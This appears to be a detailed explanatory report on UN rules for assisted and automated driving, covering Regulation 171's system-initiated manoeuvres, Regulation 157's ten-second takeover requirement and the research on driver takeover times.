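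The 01 series is more permissive than the 2024 text when a driver brakes during assisted driving. It allows speed control to resume by itself if the braking has slowed the car by no more than 30 km/h in 2 seconds. China's 2025 draft contains the same rule, which is why its drafters could describe it as consistent with Regulation 171. A steering override ends a manoeuvre unless the driver is steering in the same direction as the system or making only a small correction.

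Carmakers might have avoided these conditions by getting approval under the older Regulation 79. In January 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed to close that route by requiring any vehicle with hands-free steering or system-initiated manoeuvres to comply with the 01 series or a later one.

### The 02 series and the dispute over evidence

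In January 2026, GRVA adopted a draft 02 series that extends system-initiated manoeuvres. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) describes the additions as hands-off manoeuvres on motorways and hands-on manoeuvres on all types of road, including city streets.

| Version | Status | Where the system may initiate manoeuvres | Notice to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2024) | In force since September 2024 | Main requirements never written | At least 3 s where possible, before the supplement removed these manoeuvres |
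| 01 series | In force since September 2025 | Motorways, with hands-on requests in operation | Enough to understand the manoeuvre and the traffic |
| 02 series | Adopted in June 2026 | Motorways with hands off, other roads with hands on | No fixed time in the published summaries |

Vetoing a manoeuvre is physically harder when the driver's hands are off the wheel. In the example at 120 km/h, the driver has to do everything described above and also reach for the wheel or a button. On city streets, the driver may have to check for cyclists, pedestrians and oncoming traffic instead of one approaching car, which takes more mental effort. Lower speeds there leave more room to stop, but a turn across a cycle lane can become dangerous within a few metres.

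At the GRVA meeting, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had done evaluations or surveys before adopting more amendments. Norway's representative raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the task force's chair replied that each phase of the work added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in earlier versions. GRVA's chair added that the regulation was expected to improve safety, and invited all delegations to submit data.

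The task force chair's reply does not answer China's question. An amendment that adds uses builds on the existing ones, so it needs evidence about them at least as much as an amendment that fixes faults does. Such evidence was also hard to obtain, because the 01 series had been binding for less than four months when GRVA adopted the draft of its successor. By then, there can have been very little experience on the road with system-initiated manoeuvres under the UN rules.

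Norway was concerned that system-initiated manoeuvres, as well as hands-off driving, might bring DCAS too close to automated driving. The law distinguishes DCAS from automated driving, so the concern makes more sense as one about driver behaviour. A car that chooses its own lanes, overtakes and turns at junctions seems to its driver much like a car that drives itself, so the driver may supervise it less closely.

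ETSC makes the same criticism more forcefully. Mütze said that having people monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second when it fails is "a recipe for disaster". The council also points out that cameras cannot detect when a driver's mind is wandering. It wants an EU road safety agency to investigate crashes. It describes Europe as "driving blind" compared with the United States, where manufacturers must report crashes involving these systems to NHTSA.

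"Split second" overstates the problem for a manoeuvre that the system announces properly, since the 01 series requires enough time for a veto. It fairly describes a failure mid-manoeuvre, for example if the system misses a motorcycle and moves into its path. No notice period helps the driver there, because the system announced only the lane change, not the mistake. ETSC's point about cameras also applies to the requirement that the driver look in an appropriate direction, because the system can register a look at the mirror even if the driver has not noticed the approaching car.

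The 02 series partly meets the demand for data by requiring manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences to approval authorities and send periodic reports. In December 2025, the EU's Joint Research Centre proposed reporting on system-initiated manoeuvres made while the driver is disengaged, according to a document list on GlobalAutoRegs. Such reports could eventually show how often drivers are too disengaged to use their veto. However, they would go to the approval authorities rather than the independent agency that ETSC wants, and only after the cars are on sale.

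The last changes before the vote were mostly technical. GlobalAutoRegs' list of them includes a threshold of "more than 2 seconds" in the rule on driving off, and a date of 1 September 2029 from which authorities will no longer have to accept certain type approvals, presumably those under earlier versions. The summary includes no change to the notice before a manoeuvre.

WP.29's administrative committee adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The Council of the EU, which sets the EU's position before each meeting, explains that such decisions need a qualified majority of the parties present and voting. The session ran from 23 to 26 June. If the UN allows the same six months for objections as it did for the 01 series, the new rules cannot become binding before late December 2026.

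Delegates were still debating where cars may use these functions. One proposal would treat a "highway-like road" much like a motorway. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this means a road with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions, and no junctions, railway crossings or pedestrian crossings at road level. In May 2026, China's expert objected that the concept did not fit the country's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring. France's expert said it was meant only for the 02 series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. GRVA nevertheless sent a supplement to the 01 series, amended by the document containing this definition, for a vote in November 2026.

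CLEPA submitted three further proposals to clarify the 02 series, but the task force left them for a later supplement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The task force has since paused its work until it receives concrete proposals. It has also asked for feedback on how the existing provisions work in practice. China and Norway had made a similar request before the 02 series went to a vote.

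## The ten-second handover in the UN lane-keeping regulation

UN Regulation 157 normally requires a car that is driving itself on a motorway to give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over before it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which drive without human supervision, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

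The UN Treaty Collection lists the regulation as registered in January 2021. The first version limited lane-keeping systems to 60 km/h. The timings below come from the 01 series of amendments, which raised the limit to 130 km/h, as published in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023).

### Checking that someone can take over

The driver does not have to supervise an active ALKS, but must stay in the seat, belted and able to respond. National traffic law governs what else the driver may do.

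The car checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, open eyes, a conscious movement of the head or body, or use of a control reserved for the driver. It must have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver immediately, and issue a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds. This check should detect a sleeping driver, though someone watching a film on the car's display can pass it.

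Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has detected both signs. The car may treat the driver as available for another 30 seconds and then sound the warning for 15. With the 10-second wait after the transition demand, 55 seconds could pass before the car starts to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 2 kilometres in that time. Regulation 171 requires a supervised car to begin a controlled stop within 18 seconds of the driver looking away. The longer delay is defensible only because an ALKS does not depend on the driver to notice hazards.

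### When the car must issue a transition demand

| Situation | When the transition demand must start |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as the end of the motorway | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | On detection |
| Failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection |
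| Driver leaves the seat | After more than 1 second |
| Driver unfastens the seat belt | Immediately |
| Driver seems unavailable | After 15 seconds of warning at the latest |
| Driver uses the brake, accelerator or direction indicator | When the input is large enough to look intentional |

For planned events, the rule in effect sets a minimum distance for issuing the demand. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally use in a minimum risk manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop. Unless it slows down while waiting for the driver, it must issue the demand at least 524 metres before the event. At 60 km/h, it covers 167 metres in 10 seconds and needs about 200 metres in total.

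An unplanned event may leave the driver much less time. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds at that speed. If a lorry's load is blocking the lane at that distance, the car cannot give the driver 10 seconds to avoid it.

The system has to avoid it instead. UNECE requires an ALKS to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. Braking from 130 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, so the minimum detection range leaves 20 metres, or about half a second, for the system to recognise the obstacle and apply the brakes. On a slippery road, where the car cannot brake that hard, it must drive more slowly.

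### What the ten seconds require

A transition demand starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a physical signal such as vibration. The car shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Within 4 seconds, it must escalate the demand and add a physical warning, unless it is stationary. Any film or game on the car's own display stops at once, but the car can't control the driver's phone, so a driver using one has to notice the warning.

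If the driver still does not take over, the car must start the minimum risk manoeuvre, "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand". The regulation sets no latest time, so a manufacturer could let the car wait 20 seconds, provided it can still drive safely and will stop before any planned event. The regulation also does not define a takeover after 9 seconds as quick enough, because it governs only the car's behaviour.

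Until the driver takes over, the system remains responsible for the whole driving task. It must keep following traffic rules and braking for hazards. It may slow the car but not stop it, unless the situation requires a stop or a braking pulse used as a warning halts a car already travelling below 20 km/h. It must operate the lights, wipers and demister as needed so that the driver can see the road.

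The 10 seconds are therefore a minimum wait for a class of system that UNECE has already defined as unsupervised. A driver control assistance system that warned its driver 10 seconds before reaching any of its limits would still be supervised, because the driver would have to correct its mistakes before and during the warning. An ALKS remains unsupervised even after a severe failure, when the regulation allows it not to wait at all.

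A severe vehicle failure is one that would also affect manual driving, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A severe ALKS failure is a very unlikely fault that affects the system's safe operation, such as one in an essential electronic control unit. In either case, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, and the manufacturer must declare in advance which failures will trigger this. Losing one sensor does not normally count as severe, so an ALKS must have enough redundancy to drive for at least 10 seconds after losing a camera or radar.

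### If nobody takes over

A minimum risk manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 9 seconds, so a driver who missed the transition demand gets more urgent signals and another chance to take over. The car may brake harder for very short periods to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until the car is restarted.

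Where the car stops is a harder problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status report of the ACSF informal group* (2019) records that in January 2019 the chair of GRVA noted a concern that the manoeuvre should not automatically leave a car in a live traffic lane. A year later, the carmakers' association OICA argued that the system should be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, and the UK agreed, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But the early text, as in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), required an ALKS to keep inside its lane, so a car whose driver had fainted in the middle lane of a motorway would stop there.

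The 01 series requires any ALKS that operates above 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, such as on a hard shoulder. It must normally wait 3 seconds after starting the manoeuvre before it begins to change lanes. It may make an approaching driver brake at up to 3.7 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² for an ordinary lane change, because staying in a fast lane would also be dangerous. Systems limited to 60 km/h may still stop in their own lane.

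### Override, and when the car may resist it

The driver can turn the system off with a dedicated control, which must be protected against accidental use, for instance by requiring a long press or a double press. The car's design must also ensure that the driver is in control of the steering at that moment, for instance by having the control on the wheel. The effect of other driver actions depends on whether the driver is holding the wheel.

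| Driver's action | Immediate effect | Does the system switch off? |
|---|---|---|
| Steers with enough force for long enough | Overrides the steering | Yes, if the driver is holding the wheel and the system does not suppress the input |
| Brakes harder than the system while holding the wheel | Overrides speed control | Yes |
| Brakes harder than the system with hands off the wheel | Overrides speed control | No, but a deliberate press starts a transition demand |
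| Accelerates while holding the wheel | May override speed control | Yes, if it overrides |
| Accelerates with hands off the wheel | May override speed control | No, but a deliberate press starts a transition demand |
| Takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand or minimum risk manoeuvre | None | Yes, once the system confirms that the driver is attentive |

This arrangement avoids the weakness of Regulation 79, under which a car can switch off its steering assistance when nobody is holding the wheel. If a driver wakes up and brakes hard, the car slows, but the system keeps steering until the driver takes hold of the wheel. The accelerator gives the driver less control than the brake does. A driver whose hands are off the wheel cannot use it to make the system follow another car more closely than the rules allow.

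Regulation 171 caps the effort needed to override the steering at 50 newtons, but Regulation 157 gives no figure. The manufacturer must set thresholds for force and duration that vary with signs of the driver's attention, such as looking at the road or the mirrors, and justify them to the technical service. Presumably the thresholds will be lower for a driver who is watching the road than for one who knocks the wheel while reaching for a bag.

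As under Regulation 171, the car may not switch automatically to another continuous assistance function when the driver takes over. It may gradually reduce its steering support, and emergency systems such as AEBS must stay on.

UNECE states in the introduction that the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed provisions allow exceptions. If the system detects that a driver's input is creating an imminent collision risk, it may reduce or suppress the effect of that input on any control. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the risk has passed. After a severe failure, the manufacturer may use different override and deactivation strategies, subject to assessment by the technical service.

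Suppose a driver looks up from a film, mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and pulls the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane. The ALKS has been tracking the lorry and may resist. Under Regulation 152, by contrast, the driver must be able to interrupt emergency braking with a deliberate action. The difference is reasonable because the driver of an ordinary car has normally been watching the traffic, while an ALKS driver may not have looked at it for half an hour. However, an ALKS with a faulty view of the next lane could also resist a driver steering around a real obstacle. The ALKS regulation allows the system to suppress the driver's steering but does not require it, so two approved cars may respond differently.

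Delegates recognised early that cars posed a legal difficulty if they did not carry out every driver input. In 2019, Japan's expert suggested discussing such cars with WP.1, which oversees the road traffic treaties, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Article 8(5bis) of the Vienna Convention offers one answer, because it accepts systems that conform to the UN vehicle regulations and does not separately require an override.

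Every ALKS car must have a data recorder that logs transition demands, minimum risk manoeuvres, overrides and any suppression of the driver's input. Each timestamp need only be accurate to within a second. This is enough to check whether a demand lasted about 10 seconds, but not to measure a driver's reaction to the nearest tenth of a second. If several events share a timestamp, the record must show their order.

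### The competent driver model

The UNECE regulation also includes a model of a competent and careful driver, who responds in much less than 10 seconds. The model represents an attentive driver, not one returning from another activity. Regulators can use it to decide which collisions an ALKS should be able to avoid.

The annex applies the model to three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, it counts as preventable, and the ALKS is expected to avoid it too. If the simulated driver crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable, although under the annex, an ALKS is expected to avoid some of these collisions as well.

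The first version of the model only brakes. When another car cuts in, the clock starts once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, which is as far as cars normally wander. The simulated driver then goes through three stages:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Recognises the risk | 0.4 s |
| Decides and starts to brake | 0.75 s |
| Builds up to a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 0.6 s |

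The driver therefore starts braking after 1.15 seconds and reaches full braking after 1.75. If the ALKS car is doing 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h cuts in, the closing speed is 5.6 m/s. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before the driver brakes and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match, so the collision is preventable if the gap is more than 10 metres when the 1.15 seconds begin.

In the second version, the driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to the risk. This version compares the gap with two distances, a longer one that would allow comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and a shorter one that would require 6 m/s². Both distances include a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and assume that the other car may brake at 7 m/s². In the same example, the driver would begin to respond at a gap of a little over 40 metres and would brake at 4 m/s² or more once the gap fell below about 29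 metres. This driver can avoid some collisions that the first one cannot, because the first waits for a clear danger.

The choice of model can therefore change whether a crash counts as preventable. The regulation lets manufacturers and authorities take guidance from either. For cut-ins, it also has a binding formula, under which the system must avoid the collision if the time to collision exceeds the closing speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds. Time to collision is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and the car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. In the example, the limit is 0.8 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres at that later point.

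None of these calculations shows how long a distracted driver needs to take over. The simulated driver is already watching the car that cuts in, but a driver who has been reading must first look up, understand the traffic and take hold of the wheel.

### From four seconds to ten

In November 2015, the UN drafting group for automated steering agreed on a transition time of 4 seconds in normal operation, with an immediate warning in an emergency. GlobalAutoRegs' *Japan proposal for ACSF automated-to-manual steering transition time requirements* (2015) records that Japan had suggested 2 to 4 seconds, depending on factors such as whether the road was straight or a collision was imminent.

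The group had looked at simulator studies from Japan and disagreed about what they proved. Sweden and the Netherlands were concerned that the times in one study were too low, while OICA thought 4 seconds should be enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In another study, some of the participants came from the countries negotiating the rule. The Dutch representative pointed out that the participants knew something was going to happen, so their times were probably a minimum. Germany's representative found the test realistic because some of the drivers were very drowsy, which the minutes attributed to jet lag (GlobalAutoRegs). The drowsiness may have made the test more realistic in some ways, but the Dutch objection is more important because people respond faster when they expect a warning, and motorists may go for weeks without one.

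The discussion also suggests that the 4 seconds depended partly on what the technology could do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the chair expected systems to achieve 4 seconds by the time the regulation took effect, and the Netherlands called that figure the minimum. A car that needs the driver to deal with a hazard can give only as much notice as its sensors allow. The 150-metre sensor range that UNECE now requires at 130 km/h gives just over 4 seconds.

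The group was first amending Regulation 79, on steering. In September 2018, GRVA agreed that the work needed a new regulation because it went beyond the scope of the old one (GlobalAutoRegs' *Status report of the ACSF informal group* (2018)). That year the group also received several studies of handovers, including one by the Korean institute KATRI that compared takeover times by demographics, behaviour and strength of warning. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions* lists the KATRI study alongside a Japanese proposal on transition demands and comments from industry.

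The 10-second figure was familiar by then, at least as an illustration. In a Japanese workshop slide, Inagaki shows a Level 3 car requesting that its driver take over within 10 seconds, then asks how long the time buffer should be. In the UN papers, a European Commission draft from November 2019 had "[10 sec]", with the brackets marking unsettled text. GRVA worked through the remaining brackets in February 2020, and the proposal for the new regulation went to WP.29 that April, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*.

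The 2015 minutes record why 4 seconds was chosen, but the later summaries contain no similar reason for 10. The most likely explanation is that the system's task had changed. Once an ALKS had to avoid obstacles by itself and keep driving after a transition demand, the time available to the driver no longer depended on sensor range. That made a longer wait technically possible, and 10 seconds was a round number well above the earlier estimates.

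Critics have called the ten-second handover both too short and too long. Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers, and the Association of British Insurers argued that the technology gave drivers only 4 seconds to avoid an incident at motorway speeds, when studies suggested they needed more than 15. Regulation 157 weakens this argument because it requires the ALKS to brake for an obstacle that it detects during the handover. The argument is stronger if the ALKS misses the obstacle, but then the system may not issue a transition demand, and a 15-second minimum would not help either.

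In its call for evidence on these systems, the UK government asked whether 10 seconds is fast enough to comply when the police signal a car to pull over (SCL's *DfT calls for evidence on use of automated lane keeping on motorways*). A longer wait gives the driver more time but delays any response that only the driver can make. The 01 series partly addresses this by requiring the system itself to respond to emergency and enforcement vehicles. Later British research found that some people took longer than 10 seconds to take over, according to IOTA's *DfT concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems*.

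### Motorway speeds and lane changes

The 01 series took effect on 4 January 2023. It raises the speed limit and allows an ALKS in a car or van to change lanes for ordinary reasons such as overtaking. The system doesn't need the driver's approval or have to give the driver time to veto the change. It only has to show a visual signal, which a driver who is reading may not see. The driver is a safeguard against a bad lane change under Regulation 171, but an ALKS has to judge the traffic alone.

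The rules for checking the next lane are correspondingly stricter. If an ALKS detects nothing behind, it must assume that a car is approaching just beyond sensor range at 30 km/h above the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. A supervised system under the 2024 text of Regulation 171 never has to assume more than 130 km/h. On a German motorway without a limit, an ALKS car doing 120 km/h therefore needs a rear sensor range of at least 58 metres, against 36 metres for the supervised car.

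Even 58 metres is less than half the gap a car approaching at 200 km/h needs to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s². A 2025 amendment addresses this by allowing ordinary lane changes only on roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. WP.29 adopted it by 37 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025). Manufacturers would presumably need better rear sensors to offer lane changes on unrestricted motorways.

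An ALKS is also designed to avoid starting an ordinary lane change if a transition demand is known in advance to fall in the middle of it. Otherwise the driver might look up to find the car halfway between lanes. An unplanned event can still trigger a transition demand during a lane change.

### Cars sold and withdrawn

IOTA notes that Mercedes-Benz was the first manufacturer to get a Level 3 system approved under Regulation 157, from Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). Mercedes-Benz sold the system, Drive Pilot, in the S-Class and the electric EQS. BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3, which worked at up to 60 km/h, in the 7 Series. Mercedes-Benz later raised its own limit from 60 to 95 km/h, at which speed a car covers 264 metres in 10 seconds. Both limits were well below the 130 km/h that the 01 series permits.

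A system limited to 60 km/h is useful mainly in traffic jams, which may explain some of the weak demand. BMW is dropping its system this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to withdraw Drive Pilot too. Because sales have been weak, few drivers have ever received a real transition demand, but weak sales are little evidence either way on whether 10 seconds is safe.

Regulation 157 remains in use, and GlobalAutoRegs lists further amendments for a vote in March 2027, including one on cars that cross borders with an ALKS active. Manufacturers will also be able to get an ALKS approved under the new UN regulation on automated driving systems, and a 2026 proposal would exempt systems already approved that way from Regulation 157 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026)).

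## Experiments on how long drivers need to take over

In experiments, drivers take just under 3 seconds on average to make their first deliberate control input after a transition demand. The 10 seconds in Regulation 157 is more than three times that average, but some drivers take several times longer than average, and drivers need much longer to settle back into steady manual driving.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on handovers and found no agreement on a takeover time that applies to every situation. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent, because smaller inputs may be accidental or may only steady the car.

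The review's broadest figures come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which gathered 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Each of the 520 figures in the data is the mean or median for a group of drivers in one experimental condition, though Liang and colleagues describe them as 520 takeover cases. The range is therefore between group averages, and individual drivers' times must have varied by at least as much.

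The extremes also come from very different tasks. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Near the short end, drivers who had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

For real roads, the review relies on Favarò and colleagues, who collected data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds.

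### What makes a takeover slower

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which holds most other factors constant. The table shows the average effect on mean takeover time.

| Change in conditions | Effect |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Driver holds a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic is present | +0.49 s |
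| Driver does a visual task with nothing in their hands | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Car issues a request, instead of leaving the driver to notice the problem | −0.58 s |
| Driver is taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Request uses sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even though older people generally have slower reactions. Older drivers may compensate by paying less attention to other tasks or by taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

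These effects can add up. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model in which each condition multiplies the takeover time. It starts from 2.15 seconds for a driver who is doing a visual task without holding anything and hears an urgent request. Holding a device multiplies that by 1.26, having to take account of other road users by 1.20, and low urgency by 1.59:

2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.59 = 5.2 seconds

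Low urgency makes the biggest difference, because drivers who have more time use more of it. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, shows the same pattern across 25 studies:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first. A short takeover time is therefore not necessarily a good sign, since drivers may have responded quickly only because they had to. If drivers take over in 2 seconds under a 4-second budget, a regulator cannot conclude that they need only 2 seconds.

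### Two founding experiments

In 2013, Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds in *Take over!*. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h, and gave them a visual search task on a tablet. They told participants the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the simulator requested a takeover. A second group met the same crash while driving manually, without a warning sound.

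The analysis covered 28 of the 32 participants. The researchers left out four whose eye movements showed that they had already noticed the crash.

| Result (mean) | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Acceleration from braking and swerving, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration from braking and swerving, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

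According to figures in the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers made their first input of either kind after 2.10 seconds with the shorter time budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one. They therefore used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting and 1.2 on the manoeuvre itself.

The extra time helped in some ways. With 5 seconds, three drivers stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. But only a few people in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so many of them could have hit a car in the blind spot. Both groups also braked and swerved much harder than those who had been driving manually. The difference in acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 28 people.

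Gold and colleagues showed that 7 seconds was not enough for drivers to make up for not having followed the traffic, but many later experiments used it as their standard time budget.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) gave drivers no deadline for taking over. They wanted to study routine handovers, such as leaving a motorway, which researchers had neglected in favour of emergencies. The 26 participants rode in a simulated car at 113 km/h and either read a newspaper or monitored the system. There was no obstacle on the road when they received the request to take over.

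Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those with a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more. Eriksson warned that a budget of 7 seconds, taken from emergency experiments, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in a routine handover. Such manoeuvres may be needed to avoid a crash in an emergency, but on an open road they only endanger other people.

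The slowest participants may not have needed as long as 25.7 seconds. They knew that they should respond only when they felt it was safe, so they may have seen no reason to hurry. For someone writing a rule, though, a driver who delays by choice has still not taken over. A more insistent warning might speed up a relaxed driver, but not one who is already responding as fast as possible.

### Why the mean misleads

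Takeover times are usually right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer. A time budget based on the mean would be too short for many drivers, and even a budget comfortably above the mean can be too short for more drivers than expected.

The review covers an experiment by Körber and colleagues that included young drivers having a phone conversation in dense traffic. Their mean takeover time was 3.66 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. Estimating how many drivers were very slow from these two numbers requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

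Suppose that it is log-normal, which means that the logarithms of the takeover times follow a normal distribution. If *m* is the mean and *s* the standard deviation, the logarithms have a standard deviation σ and a mean μ:

σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = ln(1 + 1.24²/3.66²) = 0.109, so σ = 0.330

μ = ln *m* − σ²/2 = 1.297 − 0.054 = 1.243

The logarithm of 7.5 is 2.015, which is (2.015 − 1.243)/0.330 = 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. Just under 1 per cent of values in a normal distribution are higher than that, so about 1 driver in 100 would take more than 7.5 seconds, twice the mean. The next table compares this with a normal distribution of the times themselves that has the same mean and standard deviation.

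| Takeover time | Share of slower drivers, log-normal | Share of slower drivers, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1 in 8 | 1 in 7 |
| 7 s | 1 in 60 | 1 in 280 |
| 7.5 s | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 s | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 6 million |

An experiment with a few dozen people could check the two assumptions at 5 seconds, where they nearly agree, but not at 10 seconds, where they differ by a factor of about 4,000.

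The log-normal assumption has some support. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their data better than a normal distribution, although their data were study means and not individual times. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, treated individual drivers' times as log-normal. But the lower rows of the table are extrapolated, because Körber and colleagues gave their drivers only 7 seconds and their experiment could not have produced a successful takeover after 7.5. A longer budget would probably also change the distribution, because groups with a higher mean tend to vary more. Across the studies Zhang and colleagues collected, the correlation between mean and standard deviation was 0.82.

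If the log-normal figures were right, 10,000 handovers a day under these conditions would include about 100 that took longer than 7.5 seconds and seven that took longer than 10. A driver who waited that long in the simulator would have hit the obstacle, whereas in an ALKS the same delay should normally end in a controlled stop. This makes a slow takeover much less dangerous, though seven cars a day stopping on motorways would still carry some risk.

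### From the first input to steady control

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input, such as braking, but the driver may still be working out what is going on. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed drivers for the first minute afterwards. They reported results for 37 experienced drivers in a University of Leeds simulator, on a motorway with a 113 km/h limit.

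In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds. The researchers divided the minute of manual driving after each switch-off into 5-second intervals. For each interval, they measured how much the car moved about in its lane and how much of the time drivers looked at the centre of the road.

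With both methods, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. At 113 km/h, a car covers 1.1 to 1.3 kilometres in that time. Drivers' gaze was fairly steady after the regular handovers. After the handovers triggered when drivers looked away, their gaze kept changing for most of the first minute. Attention to the road centre rose sharply after 15 to 20 seconds, then fell until about 40 to 45 seconds.

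Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control better when they expect the handover. But their experiment can't fully separate expectation from attention, because they timed the unexpected handovers for when the driver was looking elsewhere. The finding about lane position is firmer, since drivers took a similar time to regain control of it in both drives.

Unsteady steering is not necessarily dangerous. In the later simulator study by Liang and colleagues, every driver avoided an obstacle 7 seconds after the request, long before 35 seconds had passed. The risk is greater if something else happens during that period, such as another car braking sharply just after the driver has changed lanes. A time budget of 10 seconds covers the first input for nearly everyone in these experiments who was trying to respond quickly, but not the time their driving takes to return to normal. It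 would make sense to plan handovers for places where the next half-minute is likely to be uneventful, rather than just before a busy junction.

### How much time researchers recommend

Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments that tested specific time budgets. The recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, although mean takeover times mostly fall between 2 and 4 seconds.

The experiments differ in speed, traffic and the driver's other tasks, and in what the researchers counted as a good result. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable because they wanted handovers to be efficient as well as safe. Yin and Pan asked older people how they felt and found they preferred 45 seconds to 15. Wu and colleagues recommended 15 seconds after testing four budgets, even though drivers with 15 seconds made their first input after 3.08 seconds on average, slightly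 sooner than those with 11 seconds.

The recommendations also depend on which budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. If researchers compare only 4 and 7 seconds and find that 7 is better, they have not shown that 7 is enough. Liang and colleagues calculate from the same list that the recommended budgets exceed the takeover time by 6 seconds on average. That figure would probably be higher if more experiments had included longer budgets.

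In their review, Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, reach a peak, and then get worse if the budget becomes needlessly long. They have not measured this upside-down U curve.

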